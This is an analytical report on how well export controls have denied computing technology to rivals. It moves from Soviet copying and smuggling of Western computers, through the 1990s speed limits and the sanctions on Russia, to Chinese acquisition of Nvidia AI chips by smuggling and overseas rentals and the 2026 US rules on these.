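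The Soviet Union could buy some Western computers legally, though seldom the fastest. Cain, in *Computers and the Cold War*, describes how the United States kept Britain engaged in CoCom by letting it sell its slower computers to the East while strictly controlling faster ones. Sometimes a firm in one member country took a sale from a firm in another. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French firm.

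### The decision to copy IBM

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its East European allies decided to build a common family of mainframes, the large central computers of the period, called Ryad. They modelled the first generation on IBM's System/360 and the second on its System/370. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment since released, called this a low-risk choice because the designers knew that IBM's machines worked, saved much of the cost of research, and could run IBM's software instead of writing their own. By the early 1980s the Soviet bloc was probably using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978.

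But copying cannot start until the original is on sale. Both generations of Ryad computers reached customers about seven to eight years after the IBM machines they followed. Soviet engineers also had to adapt American designs to what their factories could make. They often spread a processor over several chips when American companies were putting it on one, because a single-chip processor required better equipment and tighter control of manufacturing.

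The Soviet Union also needed original machines to copy. Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up* says a favourite method was for Soviet agents to set up bogus companies in Western Europe, buy computers through them and smuggle the machines to Moscow. The American government seized several on the way, including Digital Equipment's VAX minicomputers. The KGB and the GRU, the Soviet civilian and military intelligence services, accounted for about 70 per cent of the most significant military-related items acquired from the West, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Diversion was easier because, of CoCom's 17 members, only the United States controlled what happened to its goods after they reached the first foreign buyer.

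*The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, recounts the best-known diversion. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with banned computer-controlled machine tools, which helped it build quieter submarines. The Norwegian paperwork listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese paperwork listed them as an older model that CoCom did not control. Company staff kept updating the software at the Soviet site until 1984.

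Soviet agencies then wasted some of what they had obtained. Galeev and Sastry draw on Soviet archives to describe a truck factory, a military plant, the state tourist company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Ministries outbid each other and asked several intelligence services for identical machines.

### How far behind the Soviet Union was

| Period | Product | Estimated Soviet lag |
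|---|---|---|
| Through the 1970s | Magnetic core memory | About 5 years |
| 1970s | Mainframes | 7 to 8 years |
| Early 1980s | Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Early 1980s | Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Early 1980s | High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| 1984 | Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| 1991 | Processors for personal computers | At least 6 years |

The last row comes from a joint study by the American and Russian academies of sciences, cited in Johnston (1998), *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*. The study found that Russian manufacturers in 1991 could not yet match Intel's 386 processor, introduced in 1985. The other rows come from the CIA assessment. A 1983 intelligence estimate, in CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet technology for future weapons about five years behind the West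 in general, and as much as 15 years behind the United States in some areas of computing.

Most of these lags measure the time between each side's first deliveries of equivalent machines to customers, so they don't reflect how many machines each side made or how well they worked. The CIA thought the true gap for ordinary mainframe users was about four years longer. Companies outside the Communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the agency suspected that the Soviet Union made between a hundredth and a thousandth as many.

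Effective denial therefore varied greatly among Soviet buyers. The CIA believed that high-priority military and civilian projects with modest computing needs had enough computers. Factories and the Soviet Union's allies had to wait or do without. Denial was close to total for work that needed a supercomputer, such as some missile defence calculations, because the Soviet Union had nothing comparable to the American Cray-1, first delivered in 1976.

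### Controls or the Soviet system?

The CIA hardly mentioned the embargo when explaining the lag. It blamed central planning, which could not respond quickly to design changes, and secrecy, which led institutes to repeat each other's work. Managers had production quotas to meet and no reward for taking risks on new products. Officials also worried that widespread computers would loosen the state's control of information.

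One purchase that export controls allowed supports this view. A Japanese company built the Soviet Union a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory that resists radiation, and handed it over in December 1976. The contract rated the factory at 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 per cent of its capacity, because Soviet metals were too poor.

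Others give the embargo more credit. Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, treats it as part of a deliberate and successful American-led strategy to disadvantage the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry also conclude that CoCom worked despite its leaks, although their evidence about ministries competing for the same computer could equally support the CIA's view. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, argues that the two causes cannot be neatly separated, because changes in Western controls changed Soviet technology policy.

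The Soviet system probably explains most of the shortfall in quantity and reliability, since the same managers would have run the factories even with free access to Western machines. The embargo probably mattered more for the fastest machines and for manufacturing equipment. The CIA expected that complete Western factories or detailed production know-how would let the Soviet Union narrow a particular gap, at least for a while, so withholding them must have had some effect. A firmer answer would require a comparison with a centrally planned economy that could buy Western computers freely, and none existed.

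### The speed limits of the 1990s

When supercomputers first went on sale in the 1970s, they were huge and rare, and customers needed the maker's help to run them. Only the United States and Japan mastered the technology, and in 1984 they agreed to control supercomputer exports. Johnston judges that this worked until the middle or late 1980s. Then smaller computers began to reach similar speeds, and American manufacturers lobbied for a clear numerical threshold below which they could sell freely.

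Washington came to set its export limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a calculated peak speed. In 1993 it raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 2,000. From January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers, with no limit for close allies and a near-total ban for states such as Iran. The third tier included Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. A civilian buyer there could get a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while a military buyer needed a licence from 2,000 MTOPS upward. The government then kept raising the civilian limit, and in August 2000 it applied a single limit to both kinds of buyer.

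| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| Just before January 2002 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months, as officials followed the market. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers expected to sell eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS within months, so the government set the limit just above that, at 28,000. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rule, civilians in Russia would have needed an American licence to buy many of them.

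Clusters, in which many ordinary computers work on parts of a calculation at the same time, were a bigger problem for the controls than faster processors. By May 1999 engineers had built clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that Washington set more than a year later. They used readily available parts, none of which needed a licence. In *Export Controls* (2000), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that controls on individual computers were ineffective for this reason.

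A cluster was still an imperfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running one was harder than building it, because the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand without the manufacturer's software. MTOPS did not measure how fast a machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. The 2026 rule on AI chips partly corrects this by limiting memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic speed.

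### When is a computer controllable?

The 1996 limits drew on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned, *Building on the Basics* (1995), by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. They treated controllability as a comparison between how difficult a computer is to track and how much government and industry will pay to track it. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), they named six factors:

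- the computer's speed
- how easily its owner can upgrade it
- its physical size
- how many units the maker sells
- whether the maker sells directly or through resellers
- the price of the cheapest version

Desk-sized computers sold by the thousand through resellers are nearly impossible to track, unlike room-sized ones with a few dozen known owners. Goodman and colleagues reasoned that a computer becomes uncontrollable after about two years of open sale, when the first owners begin to replace it and the maker no longer knows where the old machines go. They judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995 and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997.

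A sensible limit on computer speed must be above the speed of ordinary computers, which nobody can track, and below the speeds that dangerous work requires. For the upper bound, Goodman and colleagues found that many American national security programs ran at about 7,000 MTOPS or at 10,000 and above. If ordinary computers become fast enough for the dangerous work, no limit is right, because any limit will either allow the work or require a licence for goods that nobody can track.

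GAO objected that Goodman and colleagues had offered no empirical evidence for their floor. They presumed that some computers would leak to countries of concern and said the cost of preventing this had become too high, but they did not calculate it. They put the number of units that made tracking difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found little foreign competition. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the market abroad, Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls, and Russian, Chinese and Indian machines were believed to be limited.

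The clusters of 1999 showed that Goodman and colleagues were broadly right about where the technology was going, even if their evidence was thin. American companies, not foreign sellers, had weakened the control by selling ordinary computers that kept getting faster.

GAO also complained that nobody had worked out how the sales would affect foreign weapons programmes. The president's August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses, but an earlier government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on computers below the new limit. Another GAO review found that officials had based the looser limits on manufacturers' forecasts about their next processors rather than on actual sales. The changes also left the government with much less information about the trade. Commerce issued 395 computer export licences in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997.

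The looser rules let some computers reach buyers the rules were meant to exclude. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister boasted that his ministry had bought American computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. The seller, Silicon Graphics, said Russian officials had told it the computers were for environmental science. Johnston reports that the machines ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for a military buyer, and that linking them could have produced 9,000 or even 14,000 MTOPS.

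The American company Cray applied in 1990 to sell India a supercomputer, but the sale collapsed in 1993 after a long review. India, by contrast with the Soviet Union, built its own and offered it for export. Industry lobbyists called the case a horror story. Supporters of the control replied that the delay had set back India's nuclear weapons work by four years, and that India would not have needed to build a computer if another country had been willing to sell it one.

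### Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned exports that had made up 36 per cent of Russia's imports by value. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement of the effect so far in *Trade Sanctions*. They matched the sanctions lists of 35 countries, covering about 6,000 product codes, with Russian customs records and the accounts of more than two million firms. They then compared how trade in sanctioned and unsanctioned goods changed after the invasion.

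Russia's direct imports of sanctioned goods from the countries that banned them fell by 55 per cent relative to other imports, and the gap had widened to nearly 72 per cent by December 2023. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150 per cent. Russian customs records give both the country that shipped an item and the country that made it, so Egorov and colleagues could distinguish rerouting from supplier substitution. Nearly all of the increase was rerouted goods rather than replacements made in Chinese or Turkish factories, and about two-thirds of the increase was made in the sanctioning countries.

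Rerouting replaced only about half of the lost imports. Through 2023, total imports of sanctioned products were still 27 per cent lower relative to similar unsanctioned products. This is close to the fall of about a third in small-arms imports under arms embargoes. The rerouted goods were mostly genuine, with a quality weight near 1, so effective denial across all the sanctioned products was probably around a quarter.

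The 27 per cent is an average over thousands of products, and the loss for chips may have been larger or smaller. The figure could slightly overstate the loss if Russian buyers spent more on similar goods that were not banned, because that would raise the figure used for comparison. But middlemen in third countries charge for the risk they take, and when prices rise, the number of units falls by more than spending does. If Russian spending on a chip fell by 27 per cent while its price rose by 20 per cent, Russia would receive 39 per cent fewer chips.

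Russian firms that had relied on sanctioned imports ("exposed" firms) lost 14 per cent of their revenue compared with other firms. The loss was about the same in 2022 and 2023, which suggests that they had not found a good way around the sanctions. The loss reached about 20 per cent in science and technology. Output also fell at firms that had taken part in military procurement. The value of government contracts won by exposed firms fell by 31 per cent relative to other firms, so the state does not seem to have rescued them with extra orders. Their competitors did not make up the lost output, and firms that bought from or sold to them also suffered.

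These results contradict the common claim that Russia simply evaded the sanctions, but they do not show that it ran out of any particular weapon. A missile factory needs far fewer chips than a car industry, and a government at war can supply the missile factory first, as the Soviet government did when it sent its scarce computers to priority projects.

### What a leak is worth

All three controls leaked, and the value of the leaks depended on how fast the goods went out of date. Suppose the best computers double in speed every two years and smugglers deliver 100 of the latest model. Six years later, those machines do the work of 12 or 13 new ones. The buyer has to keep smuggling and paying middlemen to avoid falling further behind. Each Soviet copy of an IBM mainframe was also out of date by the time it was ready, because IBM had released newer models.

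Smuggled machine tools stay useful much longer than mainframes. Soviet shipyards could use the Toshiba equipment on one submarine after another without needing a newer version. Many of the chips that Russia buys for its weapons are probably more like the machine tools, since a missile designed around an old chip still works with that chip. If so, export controls can make each missile more expensive and limit how many Russia builds, but technological progress elsewhere will not make the smuggled parts useless.

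Rapid progress helps the side refusing to sell only while ordinary buyers cannot get the best products. In the 1990s anyone could buy the improved machines, and a fixed limit on the speed of exported computers was out of date within a year or two. AI chips partly resemble both cases. The chips that Chinese companies obtain by smuggling lose value with each new generation, but AI chips are also small and sold in large numbers, two of the features that Goodman and colleagues thought made a computer hard to control.

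## How have Chinese companies kept getting American AI chips?

Since the United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022, Chinese companies have had more choice than Soviet engineers, who had to smuggle or copy the fastest Western computers. Until November 2026, Chinese companies always had a legal way to use powerful American chips. They ordered early when they expected a new rule, bought slower versions that Nvidia designed for China, applied for licences, bought smuggled chips and rented chips in other countries.

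Researchers measure these supplies in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. The newer B200 counts as about 2.5 units.

### What the rules allowed

| Date | Change in American rules | What Chinese companies could still get legally |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above a performance threshold | Slower Nvidia chips designed for China, the A800 and H800 |
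| October 2023 | A broader test that caught the A800 and H800, and licences for Chinese companies' premises abroad | The much weaker H20, from 2024 |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Chips below the new limit, and rentals abroad |
| July 2025 | An end to the H20 ban | The H20, until Beijing restricted imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 | H200s, up to half the number shipped to American customers, after testing in an American laboratory |
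| May 2026 | Guidance confirming that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences | The same chips as before, and rentals abroad |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that sell large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | H200s with a licence, and small rentals |

The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security eased restrictions only on direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. It kept the presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' premises elsewhere. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence to put H200s in Shanghai, but would probably be refused one for its own data centre in Singapore. It could still rent the same chips in Singapore from another company without a licence.

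### Early orders and slower chips

Companies that expect a new export rule have a reason to order chips early, because the rule does not take away chips they have already imported. Import figures do not separate these early orders from growing demand, so the number of chips Chinese companies stockpiled this way is hard to estimate.

In autumn 2026 Chinese companies tried the same thing with rented chips. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) describes their worry about a bill on remote access that had passed the US House of Representatives. Reserving early worked less well for rentals, because a rental is a continuing service that a later rule can end. The November rule gave existing arrangements 90 days, regardless of how long their contracts had left.

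The slower chips were legal but expensive for their computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the ban of April 2025. Those chips amounted to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, so buyers paid roughly $80,000 per H100-equivalent. In one smuggling case that Epoch AI lists, the manufacturer's price of an H100 was about $25,000. The H20 was a better value for running finished models than for training new ones, because running models depends heavily on memory speed and Nvidia had kept the H20's memory fast.

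*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. That would give the H20 a quality weight of about 0.17 relative to the H200. Washington lifted its ban on H20 sales in July 2025, but Beijing restricted imports and sales did not resume.

### Licensed sales that did not arrive

Few of the AI chips that Washington has approved for sale to China seem to have entered the mainland. Records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee show that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". If the January cap applied to every licence, exporters could ship all of these chips only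 after American customers had received about 1.76 million of the same models.

The US also approved sales to controversial buyers. The committee highlighted four Chinese companies, and Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged Chinese military backing.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology, although Chinese companies wanted the chips. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping advanced AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved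 AI chips to China* (2026).

An H200 has about the same peak computing speed as an H100, so the stock in Hong Kong was equivalent to about 600,000 H100s. Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. The formula for effective denial assumes a single buyer, so it does not work well here, where the companies wanted the chips but their government held them back. American controls should not be credited with keeping out chips that the United States was willing to sell.

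The Chinese government's choice makes sense if it expects the US government to reverse its policy again. The cases of India's rocket engine and Israel's fighters suggest that countries have less incentive to finish their own version when they can get a foreign one, and the Chinese government may prefer a shortage now to another interruption later.

### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI, a research institute, blended two calculations to reach a central estimate that would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

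The first estimate starts with nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that disappeared from legitimate supply chains, according to indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI discounts this figure for false reports and for chips that never reached China, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI based its central guess of 25 per cent partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did reach China, the true total would be 800,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 2 million at 10 per cent and 250,000 at 80 per cent.

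The second calculation starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, then adds a share for buyers who make their own arrangements. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, which fits press investigations that found 70 to 100. This method gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 530,000 from the supply-chain calculation.

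Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total:

- American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of Nvidia equipment that went to a front company. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own inventory found only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or somewhere else.

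A plea deal makes the case of a company called Hao Global firmer, but it involved only 1,776 H100s.

| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

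The estimates in the table agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first one for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used their figure to project 2025, and Epoch AI based its count of dealers on their method. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged the dealers, the error probably affects all three estimates.

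Two senior officials from the Biden administration put the number of restricted chips in China at about 25,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. That is far below the central estimates, but Grunewald and Fist's range for 2024 began at 17,000 chips.

### The 1.5-gigawatt claim

The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip supply chain. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That much power would run about 1.1 million H100s if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, counting cooling and the rest of the server. If the chips were B200s needing 2 kilowatts each, it would run 750,000 of them, equivalent to nearly 1.9 million H100s. The top of Epoch AI's range is 1.6 million H100-equivalents, but its estimate stops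 in December 2025, while the SemiAnalysis figure presumably includes most of 2026.

SemiAnalysis bases its public argument on customs records. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as a sale to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China.

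That ratio proves little by itself, because the customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China and which can also travel through other countries. The prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a level reached only in 2026. Ordinary servers cost a small fraction of that. Chinese importers also have little reason to misstate what they bring in, because Chinese law does not forbid importing it.

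SemiAnalysis counts at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would draw roughly 0.44 gigawatts. The public records therefore account for less than a third of the claimed 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest depends on earlier years and on private data that outsiders cannot check. The $11 billion makes large-scale smuggling in 2026 very likely. The full 1.5 gigawatts is plausible, but Epoch AI's range is still the better guide for the years it covers.

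Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) adds that a Justice Department official reported no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

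### Why renting grew so large

Export law restricted who could own or hold a chip, but largely not who could use it. In January 2009 BIS advised that selling access to computing power was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, explains that a data centre could therefore serve customers who could not legally be sent the chips.

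Rented chips were also better than the alternatives. They were genuine, current models with the maker's support, so their quality weight was close to 1. Beijing's import restrictions did not apply to chips that never entered China. Large American and other cloud providers put up the money, investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese customers had reserved much of this capacity for five to seven years, and that renting was legal even from data centres inside the United States.

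American officials knew about the gap for years. The Biden administration limited some cloud access in a rule that the Trump administration never enforced, and a 2024 House bill did not become law. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), BIS was still working out how Chinese companies rented chips in August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

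An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) that data centres abroad supply about 30 per cent of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. Their article, *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*, also cites an Institute for Progress projection, made before the November rule, that this capacity would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

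Together the two estimates imply that Chinese companies have about 3.3 million H100-equivalents. That is somewhat more than Zakaria's count of chip supplies, which is about 2.7 million including rentals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares that count with a second estimate of 2.8 million, based on the work that Chinese AI companies do. The close match is weaker support than it looks, because the second estimate involved a lot of guesswork and its author already knew Zakaria's figure.

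### What the November rule changes

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of the rental channel on paper. BIS announced the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on publication on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will sell a "significant" amount of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

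The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so a Chinese customer reaches the threshold with about 760 of them, far fewer than the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies were renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. An operator that starts serving large Chinese customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence.

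Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, BIS may cut off their future supplies. BIS will review applications case by case, so nobody yet knows how many rentals will continue after the deadline. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show online shoppers and social media users. It also covers only chips that leave the United States, so it does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside the country.

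To curb smuggling, the rule also requires sellers to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the sellers file reports. The rule removes the unenforced licence requirement for model weights.

Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals are contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice when they signed contracts have good reason to object. BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

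It is uncertain how strictly BIS will enforce the rule, because BIS is part of the Commerce Department, which did not want it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Commerce had resisted it for some time, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also challenged Commerce for its reluctance to act against Megaspeed. On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

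### Early effects in China

Data centres can keep serving Chinese customers until February, so the first effects came from lenders and suppliers who acted before then. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Nanos and colleagues add that some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips.

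Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the company might need longer to develop a future generation of its Hunyuan model. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres. Both companies own a good deal of hardware in China, and Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects smaller developers such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer more because they may have to rent from their rivals. These are all forecasts, and delays in training new models would take months to become visible.

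Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that if the United States enforced the limits on rentals and smuggling and stopped licensing H200s, its lead over China in compute in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. That would halve Chinese companies' compute if the American total stayed the same. Rhodium also modelled a deal that let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, which shrinks the American lead to between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 by 2030. By then, the results in both scenarios depend heavily on how many chips Huawei and other Chinese companies can make.

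### Checking where chips are

A licence condition is of little use if BIS cannot find the chips afterwards. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare ten kinds of check that could be ready in about a year. They rate document checks as the least effective, because people can forge documents. They rate visits to data centres highly but consider them too expensive for routine use. Visits can also fail. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly deceived inspectors who came to look at the servers.

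A cheaper method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the message, and the chip proves its identity with a built-in digital signature. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the message travels both ways, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in mainland China. A slow answer is only a reason to investigate, because congestion also causes delays. The method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse.

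Auditors could also ask a customer to send back particular chips, chosen at random, at short notice. If a tenth of the customer's chips are missing, a request for 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

None of these location checks would detect a rental, because a rented chip is where its licence says it should be. To detect rentals, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors examine how much capacity a cloud company has sold to each customer, and that sellers search company records for hidden Chinese owners. They rate both measures as moderately effective. The records search takes place before the sale, so it cannot show what happens later.

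BIS would struggle to do this work alone. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still leave it with too few resources for its duties. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors to do much of the checking, but the bureau has not yet set up a way to accredit them.

Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

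The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek again before it released V4 in April 2026, and Huawei's systems could run that model on the day it came out. Running a finished model is easier than training one because engineers can tune the software for one fixed set of calculations. Training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can hold up the rest.

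Switching should get somewhat easier with time. Unlike earlier Ascend chips, the Ascend 950 supports the style of programming that CUDA uses. Tao (2026) reports in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that vLLM, a free program for running models, now supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. Once volunteers or Huawei's staff have added support for a popular model, everyone else who runs that model on those systems benefits.

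It fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with SMIC's 113 million. SMIC is also slower. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, while TSMC needs about three months for similar work.

SMIC could still make more Ascend dies than Huawei can use. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, forecasts that SMIC will be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Tom's Hardware describes a plan for a fivefold increase to 100,000, which implies a starting point of only 20,000. About 150 dies of the Ascend 950's size fit on a wafer. If 35 per cent work and each chip needs two, a wafer is enough for about 26 chips. Making 1.5 million chips would take about 58,000 wafers, which is about one month of SMIC's output at 60,000 wafers a month and three months at 20,000.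 Phone chips and Cambricon's processors need some of the same capacity, but there is currently enough for all of them.

Huawei also got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from abroad, which TSMC made in breach of American controls after Huawei ordered them through another company. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by the middle of 2026.

Only about 35 per cent of the individual memory dies work, and then about 70 per cent of the finished stacks do.

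CXMT's yield on the next generation, HBM3E, is 20 to 30 per cent, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, according to Reuters figures in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). CXMT would therefore need nearly three times as many wafers to make the same amount. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's samples performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT planned to start limited production by the end of 2026. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei is shipping its own brand of HBM but has not named the manufacturer.

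CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. A worldwide shortage has made ordinary memory extremely profitable, and a wafer of it holds more than three times as much data as a wafer of HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway.

Smugglers fill some of the gap. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors that they could export legally, so that buyers in China could remove the memory. Chinese companies pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial sellers.

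### Three forecasts

| | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | McGuire, late 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chips in 2026 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM | 1 million, or 2 million in a high case | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia's AI chips in 2026 | Not compared | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's | Not compared | Under 3 per cent, or 4 per cent in the high case | Under 4 per cent |
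| Main assumption | HBM sets the limit | Chip output grows quickly from published 2025 estimates | Each source of memory supports a certain number of chips |

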